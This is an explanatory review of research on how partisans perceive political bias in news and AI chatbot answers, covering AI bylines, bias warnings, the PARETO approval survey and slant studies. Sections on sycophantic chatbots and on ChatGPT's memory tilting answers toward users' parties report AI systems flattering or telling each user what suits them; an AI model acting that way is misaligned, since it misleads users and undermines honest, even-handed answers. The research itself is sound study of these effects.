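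The researchers expected the AI byline to reduce perceived bias most among people who already liked AI, but they report the opposite. It lowered perceived bias by 0.80 and 0.71 points among people with negative attitudes to AI, and made no significant difference among those with positive attitudes. The researchers' explanation is that the sceptics were pleasantly surprised by a competent article. A simpler explanation may be that the two groups' labels were swapped. The paper describes the attitude scale as running from 1 for "agree" to 7 for "disagree" with statements such as "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind", and does not mention reversing it. If the researchers used the scores as described, the group labelled negative was the one that liked AI, and the result matches the original prediction.

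The overall effect does not depend on that scale, but it may not apply to ordinary readers, because a byline can't influence people who don't notice it. The researchers excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited, mostly or entirely for failing to identify the author.

Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, found no such benefit. In January 2021, they asked 511 Americans to rate 15 headlines about Donald Trump from −5 (biased against him) to 5 (biased in his favour). Five headlines were slanted against him, five were neutral and five were slanted in his favour. The byline credited a staff reporter, "an automated journalism algorithm", or both. The table shows how much more favourable to Trump the headlines seemed to his opponents than to his supporters.

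| Headlines | Algorithm | Algorithm and reporter | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Trump | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| In favour of Trump | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The slanted headlines produced relative hostile media perception under all three bylines. The neutral headlines came close to producing the strict form. Under the algorithm's byline, Trump's opponents rated the neutral headlines 0.51 on average and his supporters rated them −0.37, so each group thought the headlines leaned towards the other side.

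The difference between the two sides was smallest for the human reporter in every row. But the variation between bylines was not statistically significant for the slanted headlines, so the study doesn't establish that algorithms widen the difference. Jia and Liu suggest that they do for the anti-Trump headlines, after adjusting for people's beliefs about machines, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .052). Some of the headlines were also barely grammatical, because the researchers generated them with a language model and chose not to edit them.

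The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Jia and Liu's main measure was how much of the headline readers judged favourable or unfavourable. In the gun regulation experiments, readers judged the author, for example by rating whether the article was "written by an author who opposes gun regulations". Readers might disagree with that statement without finding the article any fairer, because it is odd to say that a program called JAMIE opposes gun regulations. In an approval-based neutrality test, people judge the answer itself, so Jia and Liu's discouraging result is the more relevant of the two.

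### Less biased but less trusted

In an experiment reported in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people thought AI journalists were less biased than human journalists but trusted the AI journalists less. Jia and Liu's participants also rated human authors as more credible than algorithms, by 4.19 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale.

Other findings on credibility are mixed. *The effects of AI attribution, source priming and story topic* (2025) lists experiments in which people preferred automated authors, preferred human ones, or saw little difference. Jia and Liu cite a meta-analysis of 12 studies that helps explain why. Readers found articles by people and by algorithms equally credible when they judged the texts themselves, but found an article slightly less credible when they thought an algorithm had written it.

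A reputation for neutrality also doesn't necessarily make people want to read AI news. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts. The posts varied in several ways at once, including outlet (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News") and author. For each pair, participants chose the more trustworthy post and the one they would rather read. They judged AI news as negatively as news from the other side's outlets, although the researchers had expected it to rank above those outlets and below friendly ones.

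Participants may have avoided the opposing outlets because those outlets seemed biased, but avoided AI News because it seemed unreliable.

### What a warning of bias does to a conversation

Every reader of a news article gets the same words, but a chatbot replies to what each user writes. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) examines how suspicion of political bias affects such conversations. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told the model (GPT-4.1) to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without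 inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups:

- A control group saw only a waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems can't be perfectly neutral, with no mention of which way they might lean.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the party they opposed, which might bias its answers.
- A fourth group read a similar warning, plus information linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the opposing party. Republicans learned that Altman had donated to Democrats and once compared Trump to Hitler, and saw a photograph of Altman with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned of a million-dollar donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw Altman with Trump.

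The details about Altman were true and the photographs were genuine, so the researchers could make the same company look hostile to either party just by choosing which facts to mention.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The shorter warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and the longer one by 28% (16% to 40%). In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% after the longer warning. The general caution about imperfect neutrality made no measurable difference, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was against their party rather than to bias in general.

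After the conversation, participants rated ChatGPT's political bias from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was biased against their party. Each partisan warning made people in both parties more likely to say this, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

The difference in the control group is not by itself evidence of hostile media perception. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research that found a left-wing slant in language models' answers on American politics, so Republicans may have been partly right. They may also have heard more about "woke AI" from right-wing media before the experiment. Most people in the control group did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics.

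The warnings provide better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. But people who have just read that ChatGPT is biased against their party may simply repeat this when asked. The fall in persuasion suggests that many of them took the warning seriously.

The transcripts help to explain how the warning had its effect. People who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, as judged by a second language model that compared pairs of transcripts. If they had used the warning as a shortcut, they might have written less or dismissed the arguments without engaging. In the newspaper studies, it was unclear whether a source's name replaced careful reading or changed how people read. Here the warning seems to have made people read the chatbot's arguments as an opponent would, though a chatbot that ends most of its turns with a question prompts more argument than a newspaper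 does.

Because the model replied to each person, those who argued more also received different answers. The warnings may therefore have changed the model's answers as well as people's reactions to them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Its results also come from a single short conversation with one model whose task was to change the person's mind. The effect of the warnings did not differ significantly between strong and weak partisans.

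### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that disagree

A sycophantic chatbot flatters users and agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues compared such chatbots with disagreeable ones in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

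Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes a series of experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group discussed owning cats and dogs. The second used GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and separated chatbots that supplied facts from those that merely validated or contradicted the user.

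The third experiment found that one-sided facts, more than validation, made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The agreeable chatbots that supplied facts were therefore slanted, and people who called them unbiased were wrong. People who called the disagreeable chatbots biased were more justified, because those chatbots had instructions to challenge them. On this evidence, partisans may misjudge answers that agree with them more than answers that disagree.

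In a neutrality test, this preference for agreement would appear as relative hostile media perception. Suppose an AI answer leans moderately towards gun control and deserves a 7 on the nine-point bias scale, where 9 most favours gun control. Supporters, who mistake agreement for fairness, might rate it 5.5, and opponents, who feel the disagreement strongly, might rate it 8.5. Rathje and colleagues could not observe this pattern directly, because participants rated their own conversations and people on opposite sides never judged the same text.

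People's reactions to a balanced answer are harder to predict. The answer partly agrees and partly disagrees with each side, so both sides might be satisfied, or both might call it biased because they hoped for full agreement.

Messer (2025), in *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, found a similar preference in three experiments with 513 people. Participants who thought an AI's output matched their politics took the match as a sign of objectivity. They were also more willing to let the AI use sensitive functions on their phones and to endorse its use in decisions such as loan approval.

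People also prefer agreeable AI answers outside politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports experiments in which 2,405 people consulted AI models about conflicts with other people, and they trusted and preferred the models that took their side. Partisans may therefore rate an agreeable answer highly because they like being told they are right, without feeling that the other answer attacks their group.

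In *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek report four preregistered studies with 2,061 people. Participants thought messages opposing their views were less biased when they came from an AI than from a human, which seems at first to contradict Rathje and colleagues. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala explains that people believe AI has no intention to persuade and is not inherently biased.

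Both results can be true because they compare different things. Opposing views may seem less biased from an AI than from a person, but still much more biased than views the reader shares from the same AI. A neutrality test shows both sides an answer from an AI, so any benefit of the AI label applies to both groups and can leave the difference between them unchanged.

People can also fail to notice disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to chatbots from their own political side or the other side, which either agreed or disagreed with them. Most recognised the chatbot's position, but they recognised disagreement less reliably than agreement, especially from a chatbot on their own side. The researchers suggest that the chatbots' respectful tone made the disagreement less obvious. A polite answer might therefore seem less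 hostile than a blunt one with the same slant.

### Is a chatbot's answer more like an essay or a newspaper?

In the news experiments, participants perceived less hostility when a text seemed to reach few people, and when they could choose what to watch. Applying these findings to chatbots requires inference, and they suggest different conclusions about how people judge AI answers.

A chatbot's answer normally appears on one person's screen, so its audience is even smaller than that of a student essay. If a supporter of the Mill Street closure asks a chatbot about it and gets a balanced answer, no undecided neighbour sees that answer. This should weaken hostile media perception. But she may know that millions of people use the same product and assume that it gives her neighbours much the same answer. She would then be judging the reach of the whole system, which is far greater than any local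 newspaper's, and she could worry about its influence even if the answer did not bother her.

Users also choose to consult a chatbot and what to ask it, but they don't choose the answer, so they have less choice than a viewer who can switch from a political programme to a cookery one. They have more control when they can pick a chatbot by its politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning fact-checking chatbot over a right-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning one, so users do not always look for agreement.

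A well-known brand can act as a source cue, like a newspaper's masthead. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings changed what ChatGPT's name meant to people, most of whom had no strong opinion of its politics. As politicians and activists attach partisan reputations to AI companies, more people may already have such an opinion when they read an AI answer, and they may come to react to it much as people react to Fox News and CNN.

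Some experiments on AI news are relevant to reach, but they don't show which of these influences is stronger. Zoizner and colleagues varied the apparent social engagement on their posts, a rough cue to how many people have seen them. However, they measured trust and willingness to read, not perceived hostility, and a post in a public feed is unlike a private answer. To test reach directly, researchers could show partisans the same chatbot answer, telling half that the chatbot wrote it for one user and half that it gives this answer to everyone who asks. If perceived hostility depends on the reach of the whole system, the second group should perceive more of it.

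Neutrality tests may also produce more hostility than ordinary use does. A rater usually judges an answer to someone else's question and knows that other people are judging it too, so the rater lacks the choice and privacy that might soften a user's reaction.

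## What have approval tests of AI answers found?

In two large American surveys, people on opposing political sides judged AI answers. In one, they said whether they approved of an answer, and in the other, they said which of two answers was more biased and in which direction. On average, both sides approved of even-handed answers, although research on news coverage would have led us to expect both to complain about them.

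### From Wikipedia's rule to a survey

The idea of maximum equal approval comes partly from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Under that policy, the main participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits, even if they still disagree with each other. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, turned this policy into a measurement. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side and count the percentage who say it fairly includes their perspective. The most neutral answer is the one that all sides approve at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible.

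Maximum equal approval lets an answer persuade people as long as both sides accept its presentation as fair. Stray rejected the simpler idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train a model that way by measuring people's voting intentions before and after a conversation and penalising any shift, but the model would then have to hide or argue against good evidence whenever that evidence might persuade someone.

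Stray wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly represented their view among others, not whether it was the text they wanted. A supporter of the Mill Street closure could say that a balanced answer represented her view fairly, even if she would rather read one that argued for closure.

Stray expected hostile media perception to lower the scores. As an example, he asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and generated three answers. One concluded that it wasn't, another that it might be, and the third gave arguments for and against. Stray thought the third was probably the best default, but guessed that only 20% of each side might approve of even the best possible answer.

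That answer would still count as neutral, because no other answer would do better with both sides. Stray (2025), in *Politically Neutral AI*, a research plan written that June, presents this as an advantage because the definition works even when few people on either side will accept any answer. But an answer could also qualify as neutral when 80% of each side rejects it, so reporting that a model meets the standard is not very informative without the approval figures.

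### The mathematics of maximum equal approval

In May 2026, Stray and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition. Take a question *x* and a possible answer *y*, and let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the two sides' approval scores for that answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if neither side's approval can rise without the other's falling. In symbols, *y* is on the frontier if there is no other answer *y*′ for which

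*s*₁(*x*, *y*′) > *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *s*₂(*x*, *y*),

and none for which the same holds with the two sides swapped. The answer of maximum equal approval, *y*\*, is the most balanced answer on the frontier:

*y*\* = the *y* on the frontier that minimises *f*(*s*₁(*x*, *y*), *s*₂(*x*, *y*)).

Here *f* measures imbalance. The simplest choice is |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, the approval gap. Without the frontier, this rule would be useless, because an answer both sides detested equally would have a gap of zero.

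Only one pair of equal scores can be on the frontier. If one answer scores 0.5 with both sides and another scores 0.6 with both, the second is better for everyone, so the first is not on the frontier. Whether the frontier includes a pair of equal scores depends on the researchers' assumption that small changes in wording produce small changes in approval, so that the frontier has no gaps. If each side also has some answer that it likes more than its opponents do, the frontier must cross the line where the scores are equal.

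At that crossing, it makes no difference whether *f* is the gap between the scores, the ratio between them, or a "maximin" rule, which picks the answer whose lower score is highest. But researchers can compare only the answers they have tested, and among those the choice of *f* can matter. Suppose one answer scores 0.55 and 0.60 with the two sides, another scores 0.75 and 0.59, and both are on the frontier. Minimising the gap selects the first answer, although the second would raise one side's approval by 0.20 and lower the other's by only 0.01. The maximin rule selects the second.

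### How the survey worked

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 7,434 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The resulting dataset, called PARETO, covers 20 issues, including abortion, gun control, the death penalty and student debt, on which people disagree largely about values. Stray's June 2025 plan also included factual questions with well-established answers, but the published survey did not include them.

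For each issue, the researchers chose ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Two were neutral and eight were loaded to different degrees, four in each direction. They ranged from "What are your opinions on gun control?" to "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

Each of the 200 questions received eight answers, making 1,600 in all. Five were default answers, for which the researchers specified only the length and light formatting. These came from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, all with extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective, with instructions to state the arguments as facts and not attribute them to supporters.

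GPT-5.4 made the eighth answer by combining its two one-sided answers into a balanced one, with a brief opening, a paragraph for each side and a closing paragraph about the trade-offs. The two sides' paragraphs had to be the same length, and each side went first for half of the questions. The balanced answer therefore shows what a model can produce when someone designs it for balance, not how GPT-5.4 normally responds.

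Participants gave their position on four randomly chosen issues and rated one answer on each. The researchers grouped them by their position on each issue rather than by party. To combine the 20 issues, the researchers labelled one side of each as more conservative and the other as more liberal. Most participants took a conservative position on some of their issues and a liberal one on others, so the same person could count as conservative on the death penalty and liberal on labour unions.

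The researchers report 208,152 evaluations, but this total separately counts each participant's agreement with seven statements about each answer. Participants read and rated an answer 29,736 times, or about 19 times for each of the 1,600 answers. On a single issue, each of the eight types of answer had about 186 readings, or roughly 90 per side if opinion was evenly divided. If individual approval ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error for a group of 90 would be about 0.06 either way. The averages across all 20 issues are much more precise than those for any one issue.

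### What both sides approved of

The table gives the average approval scores. A negative gap means the liberal side approved more. The second-to-last column counts how many of the 20 issues each answer was on the frontier for, and the last column counts how many it won as the most equal answer on the frontier.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Approval gap | On the frontier | Most equal |
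|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 15 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 | 14 | 0 |

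The balanced answer won on 12 issues under every measure of imbalance the researchers used. Its approval was 0.08 higher among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals than that of GPT-5.4's default answer, so the default answers got less approval from conservatives than they could have.

Grok's row shows why the gap alone is a poor test. On average, its gap was as small as the balanced answer's, but both sides liked its answers less, and it was on the frontier for only one issue. The small average gap is also misleading because gaps in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Liberals preferred Grok's answers on some issues, such as abortion and affirmative action, while conservatives preferred them on others, such as deportation and taxing the wealthy.

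People slightly preferred answers that argued for their own side. Each side's approval was about 8% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that favored it. Stray and colleagues see this as encouraging for companies, because it suggests that users would not be strongly tempted to leave a balanced chatbot for one that agreed with them. But the survey did not offer that choice, and a small preference could have a larger effect if people acted on it every day.

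A score of 0.68 also indicates only mild approval, since it lies between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75). When the researchers averaged each participant's answers to all seven statements, 42% of the ratings of balanced answers were 0.75 or more, 4% were 0.25 or less, and over half were in between. The score doesn't disprove Stray's guess about Gaza, because that guess was about the percentage of people who would approve, and the survey didn't cover Gaza.

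Answers to both moderately and strongly loaded questions received significantly lower approval scores than answers to neutral ones, and the drop was larger for default answers. A test that uses only carefully neutral questions would therefore overstate how acceptable a model's answers are when people ask about politics in their own words.

### Where the balanced answer did worse

Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech reached 0.70 with both, but approval from both sides was harder to get on abortion and healthcare. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the answer that argued their side. On moving money from police departments to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer.

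Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all, rather than to bias in the balanced answers, which gave each side one paragraph. One participant who disliked the balanced answer on school vouchers objected that "There are not two sides of this coin" and that people who favoured vouchers were simply wrong. Vouchers were among the issues with the highest approval, so a high average can hide some people who reject the whole idea of a balanced answer.

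The researchers' explanation is plausible for abortion, since someone who thinks abortion kills a child might well object to seeing the case for it presented as one of two reasonable views. However, arguments of equal length can differ in quality. GPT-5.4 might have chosen weaker arguments for one side, or weakened that side's arguments more when it shortened them.

Participants' written comments point to other reasons. The researchers used a language model to sort the comments into common complaints. Among people who disliked a balanced answer, 45% complained that it was one-sided, and 10% complained of false balance, meaning that it treated the two sides as equal when they weren't. These figures cover all 20 issues, so they don't show what conservatives disliked about the abortion answers.

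The complaints of one-sidedness look like hostile media perception, because these answers gave both sides the same space. But since only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were this negative, such complaints account for roughly 2% of all ratings. Some may have been justified, if the participant's side got the weaker arguments.

### Do people separate fairness from liking?

Participants' agreement with the seven statements, which covered approval, fairness, bias and trust, rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues expected this because studies of news had found the same thing. They cite Meyer (1988) and Yale and others (2015), who found that readers' ratings of accuracy, honesty, fairness, balance and completeness mostly reflected a single factor.

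A factor is an unmeasured quantity that researchers infer from answers that rise and fall together. If readers' opinions of a newspaper's accuracy nearly always match their opinions of its fairness, a single number can describe both almost as well as two. That number might represent a general impression of the newspaper that readers draw on when they answer more specific questions about it.

The correlations in PARETO were moderate to strong and all positive once the researchers had reversed the scores for "biased against my view". They reasonably concluded that the statements measure a single attitude, but positive correlations alone don't prove it, because different things can be correlated, as height and weight are.

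The statement about bias correlated most weakly with the others. The researchers point out that it was the only one where agreement meant a bad opinion of the answer, and that such reversed statements take more effort to understand. But it was also the only one that mentioned a direction of bias. The weaker correlations might reflect confusion, or some people might have separated bias against their view from general dislike of the answer. The survey data can't distinguish these explanations because no other statement was reversed or directional.

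Participants' average agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their own side. Stray and colleagues report this as a sign that people lose little from balance. It also means that participants thought an answer containing only their own side's arguments was about as fair as one that gave both sides equal space.

Anyone using "fair" to mean even-handed should have rated the balanced answer much higher. Some participants may have taken "fair" to mean "reasonable" and thought that a one-sided answer made a reasonable case. Others may have agreed with the one-sided answer and so overlooked what it left out. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that people judged chatbots that agreed with them to be unbiased.

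If people don't separate fairness from liking, one side's approval is very weak evidence of neutrality, and the test relies on the other side to object. The liberal answer scored 0.75 with liberals, which alone would look excellent, and only the 0.47 from conservatives shows a problem. In that case, the seven statements also aren't independent checks. If a friendly tone or a well-chosen example improves people's general impression of an answer, it will probably raise their ratings of its fairness too.

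The change in wording since 2025 may have made less difference than Stray expected. "I approve of this AI response" is closer to a question about whether people want the text than to one about whether it represents their view among others. But Stray and colleagues found the same general pattern with every statement, including the one about whether the answer included the participant's view, so people may respond to both questions in much the same way.

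### Which way do people think the answers lean?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked about slant instead of approval. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans about answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias.

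Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven of the eight. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. On average, the answers from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

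Each model's results also varied by topic. On the scale Fox Business reports, zero means no slant and negative scores mean a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. People thought it leaned towards the Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics and neither way on the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. People thought it leaned towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and neither way on 21, so its score came mostly from answers that seemed neutral, not from large opposing slants that cancelled out.

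One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba said the country should abolish it because it denies people a second chance. According to Harrison, the answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning. The answer took a side, so that judgement is easy to understand without hostile media perception.

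A later run, reported in Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, covered the major models available by late summer 2025. People saw a left-leaning slant in every model except Gemini, and the strongest slant in Grok. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of the five models whose results Hall breaks down by party, but Democrats still saw it in three of them.

This resembles relative hostile media perception. Democrats' agreement is stronger evidence of a real slant than Republicans' complaints alone would be, because people rarely have a motive to accuse a model of favouring their own side. But we can't tell from the ratings how large the slant is. Republicans might exaggerate it, Democrats might overlook some of it, or both.

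Westwood and colleagues then tested whether instructing models to be neutral would reduce perceived slant. The answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and people saw less slant in them. Harrison adds that people considered these answers higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. The perceived left-leaning slant fell most among Republicans, whose interest in using the models rose modestly. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from fairer arguments and how much from the cautious vocabulary, since the instruction changed both.

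The researchers didn't think that people in this survey were mistaking facts for slant, because the topics were largely about values and people in both parties saw a slant. But they warned that people could make this mistake. Hall told Harrison that factually correct answers may not always seem neutral, and that answers people think are neutral may not be correct. The researchers planned to test questions with clear factual answers. Hall thought that on those questions, even a plain tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might seem biased to people.

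### Where the two surveys disagree

Both surveys suggest that most models' default answers favour liberals. OpenAI's models had the largest approval gap in PARETO and the largest slant in the first run by Westwood and colleagues. The surveys differ most clearly on Grok, which had the strongest left-leaning slant in Hall's later run but almost no average approval gap in PARETO. The surveys used different questions and tested Grok at different times, so the model may have changed. PARETO also averaged approval across issues on which Grok pleased opposite sides, so those gaps could offset each other.

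The studies also differ on whether people like answers that favour their own side. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the quality of answers scored as unslanted higher than that of slanted ones, even when the slant was towards their own party. In PARETO, each side approved most of the answer that argued for that side.

The difference may come from how the researchers decided which answers were slanted. Stray and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to write one-sided answers, so they knew which ones were slanted without relying on participants' opinions. Hall's categories came from people's judgements. If people tend to call an answer unslanted when they agree with it, some slanted answers they agree with would be counted as unslanted and raise that category's quality ratings. Hall's result therefore shows that people like answers that seem neutral, which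 is different from preferring answers that give both sides equal space.

In a statement to Fox Business, the slant survey's researchers say that a "like" button is a cruder measure than a question about slant, because a like or dislike doesn't reveal whether the person was reacting to slant. The same objection applies to an approval score. But a question about slant doesn't measure whether people would accept the answer or trust its source.

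### Later tests of chatbots

The models in both surveys are no longer the newest, and two later tests assessed chatbots' answers differently. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* analysis, published by July 2026, of the arguments chatbots presented on controversial subjects. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides. These results fit the earlier surveys, but they don't show whether opposing partisans would approve of the answers.

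*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) gives preliminary results from a study of 160 American ChatGPT users. In the days before the November 2026 midterm elections, researchers had them ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then judged the slant of each answer without being told whether memory had been on.

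With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by a small amount, an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice. The shift seems to lie in what the answers emphasised.

Even a small shift of this kind matters for interpreting approval tests. In PARETO, people on both sides rated the same text. A chatbot that adjusts its answers to each user could please both sides by telling them slightly different things, and it would look neutral if users rated only their own answers. The high, equal scores in PARETO therefore don't show that a personalised chatbot gives every user an equally balanced answer.

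### Why was there so little complaint about balanced answers?

In the UPS study, managers and Teamsters each saw an article that gave both sides equal space as biased against them. In PARETO, both sides mostly approved of answers built on the same principle. This difference has several possible explanations, and the survey can test some better than others.

A person can approve of an answer while thinking it leans slightly the wrong way, so approval scores might conceal a mild hostile media perception. Participants also rated whether the answer was biased against their view. Stray and colleagues report that both sides gave the balanced answer average scores above 0.60 across the different statements. The bias rating was reverse-scored, so a score above 0.5 means that people disagreed, on average, that the answer was biased against them.

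This is good evidence that the approval question did not miss a strong hostile reaction. It also rules out the simpler explanation that people in surveys tend to agree with whatever they read, since that habit would raise approval scores but lower the reversed score for bias. However, people rated bias and approval on the same screen, so their general impression of the answer may have influenced both ratings. Asking a separate group only about bias would provide a cleaner comparison.

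The two-sided format probably helped. Among participants who liked the balanced answer, 66% praised its balanced presentation, compared with 29% of those who liked a default answer. Readers can hardly miss a paragraph devoted to their own side, but in a news report they may have to look for their side's points among quotations and background. In a partial test comparing the two versions from GPT-5.4, the balanced version did better with conservatives but slightly worse with liberals, so it mainly evened out approval rather than raising it in both groups.

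The format can't explain most of the approval, because even the default answers scored between 0.59 and 0.72 with each side. The comparison also changes both the arguments and the layout. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to show people the same sentences in two arrangements, one with a paragraph for each side and one with the arguments mixed together.

Low stakes seem a more promising explanation. The UPS managers and Teamsters were judging coverage of their own strike. The PARETO participants took a paid survey of about ten minutes on randomly assigned issues. The text they read began by asking them to imagine that an AI had written it in response to someone else's question. Nobody's job depended on the answer, and there was no obvious audience for it to mislead. Earlier studies often found little or no hostile media perception among people with only mild preferences.

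Payment is less likely to have produced the high scores. The researchers paid participants $2.25 at first, then offered $3 when they needed more conservatives. Someone who rushed through for the money might tick the middle option or answer at random, which would pull the average towards 0.5. The researchers also asked for a written comment of at least 60 characters on each answer and removed 51 participants in quality checks.

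The survey recorded which side people took but not how much they cared, so the data allow only a rough test of whether involvement matters. Researchers could compare participants who took the same side on all four of their issues with those who gave a mixture, assuming that consistent people tend to be more committed. That assumption may be wrong for any particular issue, since someone with mixed politics can care intensely about abortion. The large fall in conservative approval on abortion fits the idea that involvement matters, but one issue isn't enough to establish it.

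PARETO cannot test the effect of blind rating, because no participant learned which model had written an answer. A conservative who distrusted OpenAI, for example, could not have known that GPT-5.4 had written the balanced answer. In the experiments with Fox News and CNN, naming the source changed how people judged the same words, so ratings might well fall if the company's name appeared above the answer.

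But hiding the name is unlikely to explain everything, since it didn't remove the signs of hostility in Jakarta. The rating in PARETO was also only partly blind, because all the raters knew that the text came from an AI, and the machine heuristic could have made them more forgiving. The survey had no group who believed that a person had written the same answers, so it can't show whether raters would have approved of the answers less in that case.

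## Can approval scores separate a slanted answer from a hostile rater?

In PARETO, the approval survey by Stray and colleagues, GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals. The answers may have leaned left. Even-handed answers could also have produced these scores if conservatives were more likely than liberals to see hostility in them, or if conservatives already trusted AI less. A simple algebraic illustration, which uses some made-up numbers, shows what a tester would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

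### Two ratings and three unknowns

Let *b* be the slant of a text towards side A, in points from the fair midpoint of a bias scale. A negative *b* means the text favours side B. Let *hA* and *hB* be the two sides' hostile shifts, which are how far each side's perceived slant is from the text's actual slant. Side A perceives a slant of *b* − *hA*, and side B perceives *b* + *hB*. A survey measures only these two perceptions, which are not enough to determine the three unknowns *b*, *hA* and *hB*.

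The 1985 study of the Beirut coverage shows how much this leaves open. Take the pro-Israeli students as side A and measure their average rating and that of the pro-Arab students from the midpoint of 5:

*b* − *hA* = 2.9 − 5 = −2.1

*b* + *hB* = 6.7 − 5 = 1.7

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *hA* + *hB* = 3.8. We can therefore calculate the total of the two hostile shifts from the ratings, but not each side's share or how slanted the coverage was. Each row of this table fits the ratings exactly.

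| Assumption | Slant of the coverage | Pro-Israeli shift | Pro-Arab shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coverage was fair | 0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Both sides were equally hostile | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| The neutral viewers were right | −1.2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| The pro-Israeli viewers were right | −2.1 | 0 | 3.8 |

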